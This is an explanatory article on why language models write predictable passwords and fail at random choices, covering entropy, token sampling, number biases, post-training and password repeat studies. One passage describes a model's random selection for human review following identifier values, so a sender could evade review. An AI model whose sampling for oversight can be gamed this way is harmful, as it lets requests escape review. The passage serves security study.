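# Predictable passwords, keys and random choices from language models

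## What makes a password, a key or a choice unpredictable?

Passwords, cryptographic keys, session identifiers and lottery draws are useful only as long as nobody can predict them. Computers normally produce them with a random generator, a program built for that purpose. People now also ask language models to make them up. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting one piece of text at a time. People ask for things like a password for a new account, a key for a database that the model is setting up, a number between 1 and 100, or the next move in a game.

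When language models are asked for a random password, key or choice, their answers often look random but are not. Researchers who put the same request to a model many times tend to get the same few answers back. *Vibe Password Generation*, by the security company Irregular, documented this for passwords, and found that then-current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wrote weak ones. The models composed these passwords themselves instead of obtaining them from a random generator. Separating the different meanings of "random" helps explain how a string can look strong and still be weak.

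### Three properties of a fair coin

A fair coin has three properties that people usually treat as one. *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the coin as its benchmark.

- Even frequencies: heads and tails each come up half the time in the long run.
- Independence: earlier tosses do not change the odds of the next one.
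- Unpredictability: nobody can call the next toss better than chance, whatever they know.

If a coin is fair and each toss is independent of the others, the tosses are also unpredictable, because an onlooker has only the earlier ones to go on. Most software, however, gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that computes a long sequence from a starting value, the seed. A good generator gives even frequencies and no visible link between one number and the next, and NIST notes that such sequences often look more random than noise from a physical source. But anyone who has the algorithm and the seed can compute every number in advance.

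Data can also do badly on statistical tests and still be unpredictable. *Randomness Requirements for Security* (Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker, 2005), an internet engineering guideline, gives the example of a die whose rolls a computer stores as text characters. The stored bits do badly on the tests because most bit patterns never occur, but each roll is still unpredictable. A password only needs to be unpredictable, but engineers normally want the bits of a fixed-length key to pass the statistical tests as well.

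A language model can also choose at about the right rate and still be predictable. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to send about 1% of customer requests, picked at random, to a human reviewer. In one batch it sent 9 of 1,008, close to the requested rate. A later batch of the same size showed the pattern in its choices. It sent 17 of the 18 requests whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1% of possible values, and none of the other 990. A sender who knew this and controlled the identifiers could avoid review, and checking only the overall rate would not reveal the pattern.

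### Putting a number on it

The unit of unpredictability is the bit. A choice among S equally likely options carries log₂ S bits, so a password picked blindly from a list of 1,024 has 10 bits, in the example that Clements (2015), in *Generating 56-bit passwords using Markov Models (and Charles Dickens)*, uses. When the options are not equally likely, one number no longer does the job. Write p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on for the probabilities of the possible outputs, likeliest first. Three measures are in common use:

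- Shannon entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Each output has a surprise value, −log₂ pᵢ, and Shannon entropy is the average surprise over many draws.
- Min-entropy is H_min = −log₂ p₁. It looks only at the likeliest output, and so at an opponent who has one guess and spends it well. If a source has min-entropy H, no single output has a probability above 2^(−H).
- The guess number of a password is its position in a particular guesser's list: if the guesser reaches it on the 500th attempt, its guess number is 500. The best possible list starts with the likeliest password and works down, and the average guess number is then Σ i·pᵢ.

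Min-entropy is never larger than Shannon entropy, and they are equal when all outputs are equally likely. Security standards use min-entropy because it is the more cautious measure. Roginsky and Sönmez Turan (2023), in *Discussion on the Full Entropy Assumption of the SP 800-90 Series*, explain that the strength of a random generator depends on how unpredictable its outputs are, and that NIST's standards for generators measure this by min-entropy.

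A password can be drawn from 70 characters: 26 capital letters, 26 small letters, 10 digits and 8 symbols. If each character is chosen independently and all 70 are equally likely, each adds log₂ 70 ≈ 6.13 bits, so a 16-character password has about 98 bits. That makes about 2^98 possible passwords. A guesser has to try half of them on average, which is about 2^97 or 1.6 × 10²⁹ attempts, far more than any computer can make.

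Now the skewed case, with a real number in it. When Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations, one 16-character string came back 18 times, or 36% of the time. Its min-entropy is therefore −log₂ 0.36 ≈ 1.5 bits. Fifty requests give only a rough estimate, but if the true share were as low as a quarter, min-entropy would still be just 2 bits. Suppose, very generously, that in the remaining 64% of cases the model wrote a perfectly random string. The measures then come out like this:

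| | All 16 characters random | One favourite 36% of the time, otherwise random |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 98 bits | 64 bits |
| Min-entropy | 98 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Average guess number | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Chance that the first guess is right | 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ | 36 in 100 |

Both averages look excellent in the right-hand column because the astronomically hard cases dominate them, which hides the third of users whose password is guessed on the first attempt. Eastlake and his co-authors made the same point with a made-up generator that outputs zero half the time and a random 128-bit key otherwise. It has 64 bits of Shannon entropy but 1 bit of min-entropy.

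Attackers will usually settle for some of the accounts if they can. Clements cites Joseph Bonneau's analysis of more than 65 million user-chosen Yahoo passwords. An attacker content with a quarter of the accounts needed a list of only about 50,000 guesses, and a randomly generated password of 17.6 bits would have protected those users equally well. So the number of guesses needed to break into a given share of accounts is often a much more useful measure of password strength than the average number.

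### Secure random generators

Standard software gets unpredictable values from a cryptographically secure pseudorandom number generator, or secure random generator for short. Like any pseudorandom generator, it is an algorithm that stretches a seed into a long sequence. But an opponent who has seen earlier numbers from a secure generator cannot feasibly compute the next one or work back to the seed. Ordinary generators used in simulations lack this protection. Eastlake and colleagues report that, for some of them, a short stretch of output is enough to recover the seed even if the program reveals only one bit of each number.

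All the uncertainty in a generator's output comes from its seed, so the seed has to be secret and hard to guess. If a strong generator turns an 8-bit seed into a 128-bit key, it can produce only 256 different keys, and an attacker can try every seed. Using the computer's clock as the seed fails for a similar reason, because an attacker who knows roughly when the program started has few values to test. Good seeds come from physical processes such as electrical noise in a circuit or the exact timing of a disk. A few hundred unpredictable bits, gathered when the machine starts, are enough for a long series of keys.

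### How a language model draws its words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. In the passwords that Irregular examined, most tokens were single characters. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025), a cryptography paper on hidden marks in machine-written text, defines a model as a deterministic algorithm that always computes the same probabilities for the next token when given the same prompt and the same tokens so far. The randomness comes afterwards, when separate software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and passes the longer text back to the model, which computes new probabilities. This step, called token sampling, repeats until the answer is complete.

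Temperature is a setting that adjusts the probabilities of the candidate tokens before each draw. At temperature T the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have about 94% and 6% at 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at 2. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together but never change their order. At a temperature of 0 the software should always pick the most likely token, although commercial services typically leave a little randomness.

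A model-written password does contain randomness, since the sampling step may well run on a good random generator. How much of it reaches the password depends on the model's list. Clements, who built a password generator from *A Tale of Two Cities* years before today's chatbots, gives a small example of how randomness is lost. In that novel the letters "ca" occur 1,397 times, and 278 times the next letter is "r". A program imitating Dickens could draw a number between 0 and 2,047, which takes 11 random bits, and write "r" whenever the number is below 278. Because 278 different draws produce the same letter, an "r" carries only −log₂(278/1,397), or about 2.3, of those 11 bits. A better random generator would not prevent this loss, which happens when many draws produce one letter.

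According to *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025), the Shannon entropy of a whole response is the sum, over its tokens, of the average entropy of the list from which the software drew each one. A position where 70 characters are equally likely adds 6.13 bits, and one where two characters are equally likely adds 1 bit. If one character has a 99% chance and another has the remaining 1%, the position adds only about 0.08 bits. A password can therefore have 16 varied-looking characters and very little entropy.

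No model seems to produce an even list by default. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) examined the lists themselves in 31,200 generations from seven models and found them far from even in every condition, including prompts without any meaning. This is expected from a system whose training rewards good prediction, and it is harmless for most writing.

### What a statistical test can tell

A model asked a thousand times for a digit from 0 to 9 will almost certainly not give exactly 100 of each, even if its choices are perfectly random. A goodness-of-fit test helps distinguish chance variation from bias. It assumes that the source follows the stated distribution, measures how far the results differ from it, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The chi-square test, which suits separate categories such as digits, adds up (observed − expected)² / expected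 across the categories. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which suits numbers on a continuous scale, compares the observed and expected proportions of results at or below each value and takes the largest gap.

A statistical test of randomness gives a p-value. The Graz University of Technology lecture slides *Statistical tests for TRNG* (2022) describe it as the chance that a perfect generator would have produced a less random-looking sequence than the one under test. A p-value of 0.3 is unremarkable. Researchers commonly reject the source when the value falls below 0.05 or 0.01, which means they wrongly reject a perfect one 5% or 1% of the time. Gu, De and colleagues asked two Gemini and two Qwen models for evenly distributed digits in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), and every p-value was below 10⁻²³⁰.

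A tiny p-value shows that a bias exists, but not how large it is, because with enough samples even a slight bias produces one. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both p-values and the size of the bias. Each model wrote 1,000 strings of 16 characters, in which each of the 95 printable characters should have appeared 1/95 of the time. All the p-values were below 0.001, and the largest gap between the actual and expected running totals was 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model.

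Passing a statistical test proves much less than failing one. If a program encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a fixed key, the output has excellent statistics, but anyone who holds the key can predict all of it. According to the NIST manual, no set of tests can certify a generator for use in cryptography, and NIST (2022) decided to revise the manual to explicitly reject using the tests to assess cryptographic generators.

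### What the opponent knows

*Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018) defines entropy relative to what an observer knows before seeing the output. A password that is practically impossible to guess for someone who knows nothing about its origin may therefore be easy for someone who does. Eastlake and colleagues illustrate this with 32 bytes copied from a random place in a large public archive. The bytes appear to have 256 bits of entropy, but an opponent with the same archive only has to find the starting point, which has a little over two dozen bits.

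Language models are public in a similar way. Anyone with an account can send the victim's likely request to the same model thousands of times and count the answers. Security analyses should therefore assume that the opponent can query the same model as the victim. Ordinary password-strength meters do not assume this. KeePass, a widely used password manager, rated one of the Claude passwords in Irregular's test at around 100 bits, because it estimates strength from characters and common human patterns and ignores the model that wrote the string.

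This assumption is cautious, since a real opponent may not know which model the victim used, how the victim worded the request or what the temperature was, and each unknown adds some guesses. But there are few popular models, and Clements likewise assumed that an attacker on the Dickens generator already had the full text of the book, so that security depended entirely on 56 random bits the attacker did not have. The number of guesses allowed also matters. In a game, the opponent normally gets one guess, so min-entropy measures the risk almost completely. An attacker with a stolen file of scrambled passwords may have practically unlimited attempts, so security depends on the guess number.

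## Why do models favour certain answers when asked for a random one?

A password is a series of small choices, and the problem is easier to see in a single choice, such as picking a number from a range or a word from a list. Hopkins, Renda and Carbin tested this in 2023 and found that models favoured certain numbers. In 2024 Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that some models were also poor at imitating a fair coin. This early work mostly used models that answered straight away, so there was some reason to hope that newer models, which write out their reasoning first, would do better.

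Models mostly fail to follow the distribution they are asked to sample from. Gu and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked for one value in each of 1,024 separate calls per condition and compared the answers with the distribution stated in the prompt. The tiny p-values they found for digits were typical. When the prompt asked for an evenly distributed decimal between 0 and 1, all four models had p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and the highest p-value for a bell curve was about 10⁻⁴². The models returned 7, 42 and values near the middle of the range too often. Qwen3-32B failed as the smaller Qwen3-8B did, and Gemini 3.0 Pro failed as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

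### How strong the favourites are

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) measured the bias in an older model, GPT-4o, with 200 calls for each kind of request. The last two columns convert the paper's shares into bits.

| Request | Favourite | Share of answers | Min-entropy | Min-entropy of a fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
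| Whole number, 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 0.04 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Whole number, 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 0.4 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Letter, A to Z | G | 47% | 1.1 bits | 4.7 bits |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 0.2 bits | 1 bit |

When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o mostly switched to a new favourite, picking 37 in 52% of its answers. In five other model families, the most common choice between 1 and 100 was 73, 47, 53, 42 or 1, depending on the family.

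Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, tested six models in seven languages, with three ranges and six temperatures, making 100 calls for each combination, or 75,600 in all. From 1 to 10, the most common answer was 7, which made up about 80% of answers from GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0. From 1 to 100, popular answers included 37, 47 and 73. A hundred calls is a small sample for a range of 100 numbers, so Coronado-Blázquez repeated part of the test with 1,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini. At a temperature of 0.8, the first 100 calls had produced 8 different numbers, and the larger run added only 2 more.

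The language of the prompt also affected the answers. Asked for a number from 1 to 5, Gemini 2.0 usually answered 3, but in Japanese it most often answered 1, which the models almost never gave otherwise. Asked for a number from 1 to 10 at the highest temperature, it answered 7 every time in English and 34% of the time in Japanese. An opponent who does not know how the victim worded the request therefore predicts the answer somewhat less accurately, although the loss is probably small if the victim wrote in English.

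### One prompt, one set of probabilities

These results follow fairly directly from token sampling. When a model answers immediately, each separate call with the same prompt draws from the same list of probabilities. If that list gives 7 a 97% chance, about 970 of 1,000 answers will be 7. Telling the model to choose evenly helps only if it makes the model compute even probabilities, and nothing in the software checks whether they are even.

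Choosing evenly is also harder than it sounds, because some models write numbers one digit at a time. To pick evenly from 1 to 30, such a model has to start with 1 eleven times in thirty, with 2 equally often, with 3 twice in thirty, and with each of the digits from 4 to 9 once in thirty. After a 1, it has to stop one time in eleven and otherwise add each of the ten digits equally often. Training a model to predict text does not directly push it towards these fractions. Gu and colleagues make a similar point about actions such as "move left" and "move right", which begin with the same token, so the first draw does not decide between them.

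When a model reasons before answering, the software also samples each token of the reasoning, so two calls can reason differently and reach different answers. This adds some variety, but nothing adjusts it to match the distribution the prompt asks for.

A model's random values look better when it writes many of them in one response, because the earlier values are part of the text it is continuing and it can even them out. This probably explains why a 2024 study, *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, which collected 100 values per response, seemed to find that models could approximate several distributions. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) compared writing 1,000 values in one response with making 1,000 separate calls, using 11 models and 15 distributions. With one response, GPT-4o did best, passing the goodness-of-fit tests on 6 of the 15 distributions, and the median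 model passed 1. With separate calls, 10 of the 11 models passed none, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Llama 4 Scout passed one, a coin weighted 70 to 30.

The evening-out is itself a pattern that an opponent could use. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked for two independent answers in one response, each of which should be "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When that probability was 49%, Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always gave 0 first and 1 second. A request for a single password in a new conversation is a separate call, so the worse results for separate calls apply to passwords.

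### The order of the options

Some preferences depend more on an option's place in the list than on the option itself. Gu and colleagues asked for a random pick from left, right, up, down and fire, and the answers leaned towards "up". When they changed the order to up, down, left, right and fire, the answers leaned towards "left" and "right". The third option was among the favoured answers both times, but two orderings are not enough to establish a rule about third place. They do show that a fixed preference for certain words cannot fully explain the answers.

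Yang and Zhang separated the effect of word order from the bias towards certain words, using 11 pairs such as "sun" and "moon". They told each model to choose either word with a probability of 50%, ran every pair in both orders, and counted how often the model chose one particular word from each pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that word 75.5% of the time on average when the prompt listed it first and 62.6% when it came second, so order had a mild effect in addition to the word bias. It chose "sun" 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured "moon", and Qwen 3 chose whichever word came first in nearly every pair.

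Position bias also shows up in longer pieces of writing. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each and to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D, but all six failed. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of its questions and at A in 4.5%, so a student would have passed many exams by always answering C. GPT-4o preferred B and rarely used D. In another test, the models described people in coats and had to spread seven coat colours evenly. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green, while GPT-OSS-120B made 54% of them red. Both models had the same instructions, so a general rule about list position would not predict these favourites.

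### Right in the reasoning, wrong in the answer

The models' reasoning suggests that they understand the request. In the traces that Gu and colleagues reproduce, the models correctly write that each of the ten digits has a probability of 1/10 and that each draw should be independent, but then name a digit anyway. Gu and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap. One trace from Gemini 2.5 Pro described a call to an internal random generator that returned 3, but the final answer was 8. Qwen3-8B wrote that one would normally use a random number function in a programming language, then gave 42 as its example. With reasoning switched off, it gave 42 every time.

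Coronado-Blázquez also ran a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which took much longer to answer. It sometimes considered about 40 candidates before choosing a number between 1 and 100. It proposed taking the number from the current time, the letters of a word, imaginary coin flips or an imaginary birthday. Often it settled on one number in its reasoning and then gave a different one as the answer. This made DeepSeek-R1 the most varied of the six models from 1 to 5 and about level with Mistral from 1 to 10, but its choices were still far from even.

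Yang and Zhang have the clearest measurement of the gap between the probability requested and how often models give the answer. They asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, raising the probability in small steps and making 100 separate calls at each. The share of "1" should have risen gradually, but it stayed near zero until the requested probability reached 50%, then jumped to nearly 100%. At a requested 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. Preferences for particular words were weak by comparison. Lowering the requested probability of "sun" from 50% to 49% cut its share of the answers from 98% to zero.

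The same thing happened with a realistic task from genetics. The prompt described a fragment of genetic material that matched two genes equally well, and said that 1,000 other fragments had already matched gene A and 1,500 had matched gene B. The models had to assign the fragment so that the final totals would reflect how active each gene was. In all 100 runs, the models correctly reasoned that they should choose A with 40% probability, but they almost never chose it. Always choosing the likelier option maximises the chance of being right on a single question, and the models may be treating the task as that kind of question. Across thousands of fragments, however, this policy would assign all the ambiguous ones to gene B.

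Jang and colleagues measured how well a model can describe a distribution and how well it can sample from one. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the results to match the target. When GPT-4o drew one value per call from five stated distributions, the average error was 0.52. When it wrote out the probabilities in a single answer, the error was 0.03. That comparison is a little unfair, because the prompt had already stated the target and the model only had to repeat it. In a harder test, the model had to estimate how the public had answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The error was 0.22 when it described the distribution of answers directly, and 0.46 when it simulated individual respondents and their replies were added up.

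On some tasks where the draws failed, GPT-4o's first choice was more than a million times as likely as its second. No temperature the service allows could close that gap.

### Human habits

Models favour numbers like 7 and 42, as people do. Gu and colleagues suggest that these numbers are common in the training text. Coronado-Blázquez argues that frequency alone cannot be the reason, because 1 is more common still and models hardly ever choose it. On this view, models have learned which numbers people give when asked for a random one. This seems the better explanation, though neither study tested it against the training data.

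People also pick numbers unevenly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) compares models with the work of the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across this study and three earlier ones, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka proposed that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous. On this account, people avoid 0 and 1 because they are endpoints, may avoid 5 because it is the middle, and avoid the other numbers except 7 because they belong to familiar groups such as the even numbers or the multiples of 3.

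Language models share some of these habits. In Ansari's tests of open models, 7 was the most likely answer from 1 to 10 in 28 of 33 cases, and the models almost never returned the first or last number of a range. They also avoided round numbers, and almost never chose multiples of 10 when the range went up to 100. Ansari notes that Kubovy and Psotka's account does not include avoiding round numbers. People may do it too, though. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal survey of 200,000 people by a YouTube channel, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100.

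People and GPT-4o have similar habits, but GPT-4o's are much stronger. About 28% of people chose 7, while GPT-4o chose it 97% of the time. Part of this difference is unsurprising, since a survey collects one answer each from many people, while a thousand calls go to a single model. But this is also a practical problem, because everyone who asks that model for a number is likely to get the same one.

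### What post-training changes

Developers build a chat model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has only learned to continue raw text. The second, post-training, teaches it to follow instructions and, in newer models, to reason. Developers have released both versions of some open models, so researchers can compare them.

Gu and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-7B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases its training materials. They asked for a random digit, switched the reasoning off, and read the probabilities of the first token directly instead of counting answers. For OLMo3-7B the probabilities were these:

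| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| After post-training | 0.6% | 0.02% | 1% | 69% | 4% | 8% | 0.1% | 15% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The base model's list is uneven but has about 2.9 bits of min-entropy, close to the 3.3 bits of a uniformly random digit. The post-trained model's list has about 0.5 bits. In Qwen3-8B, the probability of the likeliest digit rose from under 14% before post-training to 66% after, when the top two digits together had 97%.

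This suggests that post-training sharpens the preferences, and Gu and colleagues make a similarly cautious claim. It does not prove much about cause. They compared two pairs of models on one task, with reasoning off, which is not how people normally use these models. The two models in each pair also differ in everything the developer did between releases, so the comparison cannot show which part of post-training matters.

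Other work has made it fairly certain that tuned models generally choose less evenly than base models. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had already reported this from sampled answers. Ansari removed the sampling error by calculating the probability of every possible answer, which is practical for short ranges. Of 18 open model lines, 15 had a base and a tuned version that both gave usable answers, and in all 15 the tuned version chose less evenly. For numbers from 1 to 30, the total variation distance from an even choice is at most 0.967. Google's Gemma 3 4B went from 0.135 as a base model to 0.966 after tuning, when it answered 17 almost every time.

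Ansari's results also count against the idea that post-training teaches models one particular lucky number. The Gemma base model did not particularly favour 17. By contrast, Qwen3-1.7B's base model chose 17 most often, at 18%, but the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 99% and almost never chose 17. The probability of 17 rose in 10 of the 15 pairs and fell in 5. Tuning reliably concentrates the choice on one number, but that number could not be predicted from the base model.

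This comparison is weakened by the different prompts the two versions got. A base model does not reliably answer questions, so Ansari gave it two worked examples to continue, with the answers 4 and 9, while the tuned model got an ordinary request. Some of the difference in results could come from the prompt format. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem, and their evidence on cause seems to me the best so far.

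They kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Starting from a base model, they added a quarter of the change that tuning had made, then half, and so on, up to 125%. In both model families they tried, the error on stated distributions rose with the size of the change. For Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.20 with no tuning to 0.46 with the full change and 0.52 at 125%.

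Two further comparisons narrow down what kind of training is responsible. Extra training by itself does not do the damage, because a version of Qwen2.5 that had seen trillions more tokens of material without instructions had an error of 0.17, slightly below the base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.54. In OLMo-2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, the error grew at every stage of post-training:

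- Base model: 0.24.
- After training on example answers: 0.32.
- After training on preferences between pairs of answers: 0.41.
- After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers: 0.44.

Yang and Zhang had guessed that the last kind of training caused this, since it rewards a model for giving the one correct answer. It may contribute, but in OLMo-2 it added the least of the three stages. Mistral 7B also got much worse than its base model, though its developer describes post-training only on example answers. A possible broader explanation is that every stage teaches a model to give one good response to each request, even though a random pick has no best response. That fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly.

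Base models are not good random generators either. All three that Jang and colleagues tested failed on both uneven five-way distributions, so post-training amplifies an existing weakness.

Researchers can also find parts of a model that affect the choice. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, switched off a single neuron, one of the many small computing units in Qwen3-4B, and asked the model for a number between 1 and 40. The share of replies that were 17 rose from 2% to 77%, on wordings not used to find the neuron. Switching off any one of 100 randomly chosen neurons of similar weight raised the probability of 17 by no more than 0.3 percentage points. A preference can therefore depend heavily on a single neuron, but Huang and Liu say their experiments do not show how training produced the preference.

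## How predictable are the passwords that models write?

Each character in a password that a model writes depends on the ones before it. Once the model has written the first few, the rest are often nearly settled, so even a password of a dozen or more characters can be predictable. If a model instead chose each character of a 16-character password independently, with a 50% chance of picking its favourite each time, its most likely password would come up only about once in 65,536 requests. Claude Opus 4.6's most common password came up in more than a third of Irregular's requests.

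Security engineers suspected that models' passwords were predictable before anyone had measured how often they repeat. In *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits describes asking ChatGPT for random credentials. ChatGPT could have run code to generate them but wrote them itself, and Trail of Bits expected that other people who asked would get the same list. Claude gave a proper answer at first, but a bad one when the testers changed the wording slightly. Trail of Bits gave only a few examples and did not measure how often the same strings came back.

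### Passwords that fail a strength test

In an early quantitative study at Kaspersky (2025), another security company, data science team lead Alexey Antonov generated 1,000 passwords with ChatGPT, Meta's Llama and the Chinese model DeepSeek, and put them through a password-strength test. The failure rate was 33% for ChatGPT, 87% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek.

Kaspersky's wording leaves it unclear whether the 1,000 passwords were the total or the number per model, but it was almost certainly the number per model. A longer version of the announcement in Upgrade Magazine (2025) refers to 1,000 passwords from ChatGPT alone. The character counts in Malay Mail (2025) also fit only that reading. Thirteen characters each appeared more than 700 times in ChatGPT's passwords, for a total of more than 9,100 characters. If ChatGPT had written only a third of the 1,000 passwords, they would have averaged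 more than 27 characters each.

Kaspersky's own strength test uses a machine-learning algorithm that Antonov developed in 2024, when he found that attackers with modern graphics processors could crack almost 60% of passwords in under an hour. The announcement does not give the criteria for passing or the versions of the three models that Antonov used, so the failure rates are hard to compare with those from other tests. They may also understate the risk from an attacker who knows which model wrote the password, since nothing suggests that Antonov adapted the algorithm to the patterns in each model's passwords. The announcement also recommends Kaspersky's password manager.

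Kaspersky found that 26% of ChatGPT's passwords, 32% of Llama's and 29% of DeepSeek's lacked a digit, a symbol or both. This breaks the usual advice, which all three models could recite, but it is not a sign of predictability. A secure random generator drawing from the 70-character set used earlier would produce such passwords about 36% of the time at 12 characters and about 22% of the time at 16.

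ChatGPT's 13 favourite characters are better evidence. If its passwords were 12 to 16 characters long, those 13 made up more than half of the characters in them, compared with about 19% if it had chosen evenly from 70 characters. Llama and DeepSeek used their characters more evenly, according to Malay Mail, but failed far more often. This is probably partly because both sometimes wrote variants of the word "password", as Upgrade Magazine reported, and an even spread of characters does not help much when they spell a word. Some models still did this in 2026, when the security company GitGuardian found that xAI's models often made passwords by adding digits to ordinary words.

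### How often the same password comes back

A strength test compares a password with what attackers usually try. Irregular instead asked the same model again and checked whether it gave the same answer, which requires no list of common guesses. In February 2026, it sent "Please generate a password." to each model in 50 new conversations, at a temperature of 0.7. It tested Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which leaves out the standing instructions in Anthropic's own app, so people who use the app may see somewhat different results.

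Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 different passwords in 50 attempts. The most common, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times, three others appeared twice each, and 26 appeared once. GPT-5.2 usually offered three to five passwords per response, 135 in all, and Irregular listed the first from each. Only one of those 50 appeared twice. None of Gemini 3 Flash's passwords repeated.

GitGuardian repeated the exercise on a larger scale later in 2026, collecting 8,000 passwords, 200 from each of 40 models by 11 providers. The table below shows its results and Irregular's, with GitGuardian's published percentages converted into counts.

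| Model | Tester | Passwords | Different strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Irregular | 50 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GitGuardian | 200 | 70 |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma models | GitGuardian | 200 each | 100 to 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Irregular | 50 | 49 |
| GPT-5 family | GitGuardian | 200 each | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Irregular | 50 | 50 |

The 60% and 35% results for Claude Opus 4.6 are compatible. When a source produces some strings more often than others, the share of different strings falls as the sample grows, because later requests increasingly return strings that have already appeared. A secure random generator would stay at 100% for any sample a person could collect. Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of all 40 models, although it was one of the newest and most capable.

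### Different strings can still be predictable

The GPT-5 models gave 200 different passwords in 200 attempts, but this is weak evidence that their passwords are hard to guess. If a model chose evenly among just one million passwords, any two requests would match once in a million times. Because 200 requests form 19,900 pairs, a sample of 200 would contain a repeat only about 2% of the time. A tester would need about 1,400 passwords to expect one repeat. An attacker with a stolen file of weakly scrambled passwords could try all one million in seconds. Irregular estimated the strength of one GPT-5.2 password at about 20 bits, which corresponds to roughly one million possibilities.

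Any source with a pattern can be predictable without repeating itself. Consecutive serial numbers never repeat, but anyone who has seen a few can name the next. A tester's chance of finding a repeat depends on how many passwords they collect, while an attacker can learn the pattern from a handful.

In Irregular's list of 50 passwords from Claude, 26 began with a capital G, and all 26 had the same first eight characters. Two random 16-character passwords would share their first eight characters about once in 576 trillion pairs. So even the passwords that appeared only once were often the most common password with a different ending. The 50 passwords used only 22 of the 52 uppercase and lowercase letters, and six characters appeared in every password.

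GPT-5.2 began 44 of its 50 passwords with a lowercase v. In 25 of those, the next character was an uppercase Q, and 21 of the 25 then had the same four characters. If all 70 characters had been equally likely, fewer than one password in 50 would have started with a lowercase v, on average. Gemini 3 Flash began 41 of its 50 with K or k. Irregular described this as "almost half", which is about right for K and k separately, but an attacker would try both.

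GitGuardian looked for the same thing further inside the passwords by counting short fragments that a model keeps reusing. The last column of this table is calculated for random 16-character passwords drawn from a set of 70 characters.

| Who wrote the passwords | Length of the fragment | Passwords that contain it | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 characters | 96% | 1 in 10 billion |
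| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 6 characters | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 characters | 6% | 1 in 10 billion |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 characters | 52% | 0.3% |
| Models from 10 of the 11 providers, on average | 2 characters | 27% | 0.3% |
| Models from Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI, on average | 4 characters | 13% | 1 in 2 million |

Distinct passwords can still be predictable, as Llama 3.3 shows. The Llama models' passwords were distinct in 50% to 60% of cases, but nearly every password from Llama 3.3 contained the same six characters. An attacker who knows those characters has to guess only their position and the remaining characters, which are also likely to follow a pattern.

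The fragments that several companies' models have in common are the hardest to explain, and GitGuardian did not offer a reason. The companies train on overlapping collections of web text, and some may train on text that other companies' models wrote. Either could be responsible, but nobody has tested this for passwords. Because of these shared fragments, hiding which model wrote a password protects it less than one would expect.

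### Why the missing repeats give the source away

None of the Claude or GPT-5.2 passwords in Irregular's lists contained the same character twice, and only one of the Gemini passwords did. People may well take this as a sign of quality, since a doubled character looks careless. In a random string, repeats are normal. The chance that 16 independent draws from 70 characters are all different is

(70/70) × (69/70) × (68/70) × … × (55/70) ≈ 0.16.

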